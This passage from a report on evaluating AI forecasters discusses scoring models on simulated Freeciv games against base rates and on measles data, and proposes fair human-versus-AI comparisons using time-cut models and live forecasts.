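The Forecasting Research Institute has avoided the wait by using simulated worlds, including the Freeciv games described earlier. Models still forecast from a written report on a game paused at turn 60. In the version that Lee and colleagues published in November 2026, the computer runs each paused game forward to turn 210, and does this 1,000 times with different random events. If a civilization loses its capital in 300 of those runs, the real chance was about 30%.

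This removes most of the luck from scoring. A 40% forecast for that event, whose real chance is 30%, has a squared error of (0.4 − 0.3)², or 0.01. In the real world, each event happens once or not at all, so it would take about 660 independent questions of this kind to reliably tell a forecaster who says 40% from one who correctly says 30%.

Alexander thinks the institute's experiments with altered saved games could give at least a first idea of how much harder conditional and causal questions are for AI than ordinary ones, even though the real world is harder to forecast than a game.

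The AI models forecast Freeciv games less accurately than a simple base rate did. Lee and colleagues tested 24 models on 750 questions whose real chances were between 5% and 95%. The best model's average squared error was 0.103, equivalent to missing the real chance by 32 percentage points. A base rate taken from the other games had an error of 0.074, or 27 points. On numerical questions, the models' errors again grew with distance, more than doubling on average between turn 90 and turn 210.

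The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The base rate reflects how other games developed after turn 60, which the models hadn't seen. The report also leaves out much of the information in the saved game, so even a perfect forecaster couldn't reach zero error. But missing information doesn't explain all of their error, because in a simulated epidemic, a standard set of equations that used only the report did better than most of the models.

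A game is useful only if its results carry over to the real world, and the evidence for that is mixed. At 150 turns ahead, the outcome was above the models' 75th-percentile estimate 56% of the time, instead of the expected 25%. Lee and colleagues found the same error in forecasts of historical measles cases, where the figure was 82% at twenty weeks. Merrill and colleagues, however, found that more capable models' high-end estimates for measles were too high. Both findings can be true if the models' estimates were too low in most seasons but far too high in a few, since a few huge errors can dominate the average score.

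Models that did well across Lee and colleagues' three simulations also tended to do well on Metaculus' FutureEval (a correlation of 0.90), but the correlation with ForecastBench was weaker (0.37). Neither comparison shows whether the results apply to forecasts five years ahead, because both leaderboards rely mostly on short-range questions. There is also no way to convert 150 turns of Freeciv into years.

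### Comparing people and AI on equal terms

A fair comparison of people and AI would give both the same questions and information, without either knowing the outcomes. New backtests can't provide one, because people can't forget what has happened since. Consistency checks and reciprocal scoring can't either, because they don't measure accuracy.

Researchers could instead compare people's old forecasts with those of a model trained only on text from before the same date. For example, a model trained on text up to 1997 could answer the questions about nuclear weapons and borders that Tetlock gave to experts that year, and researchers could score its 25-year forecasts immediately. ChronoGPT's earliest model, from 1999, is too late for this because its training text could include news of India's and Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests. Its 2021 model could answer the 2022 tournament's questions, though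 the human forecasters had more recent news. If such a small model matched the superforecasters, that would be strong evidence of AI's forecasting ability, but researchers could infer little about current systems if it lost.

Freeciv could be used to test current systems fairly, by giving superforecasters and AI the same reports and having them forecast the same games at turns 90 and 210. The results would show whether people do better relative to AI as the forecasts reach further ahead. IARPA proposed a similar test for human forecasters in 2017, using the game Civilization. Only the ten people in the small trial described earlier have tried the institute's version so far. A proper test would need many more questions, and people would need time to learn the game, since the models were probably trained on text about its rules.

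The fairest way to compare people and AI on real events is still to collect forecasts from both now and wait. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing AI forecasters on live prediction markets and reporting the results separately by subject and horizon. If people and AI forecast today whether the same events will happen by the end of each year from 2027 to 2031, the first results would arrive in about a year. The five-year results would not arrive until the end of 2031, and they would apply to the AI systems of 2026.
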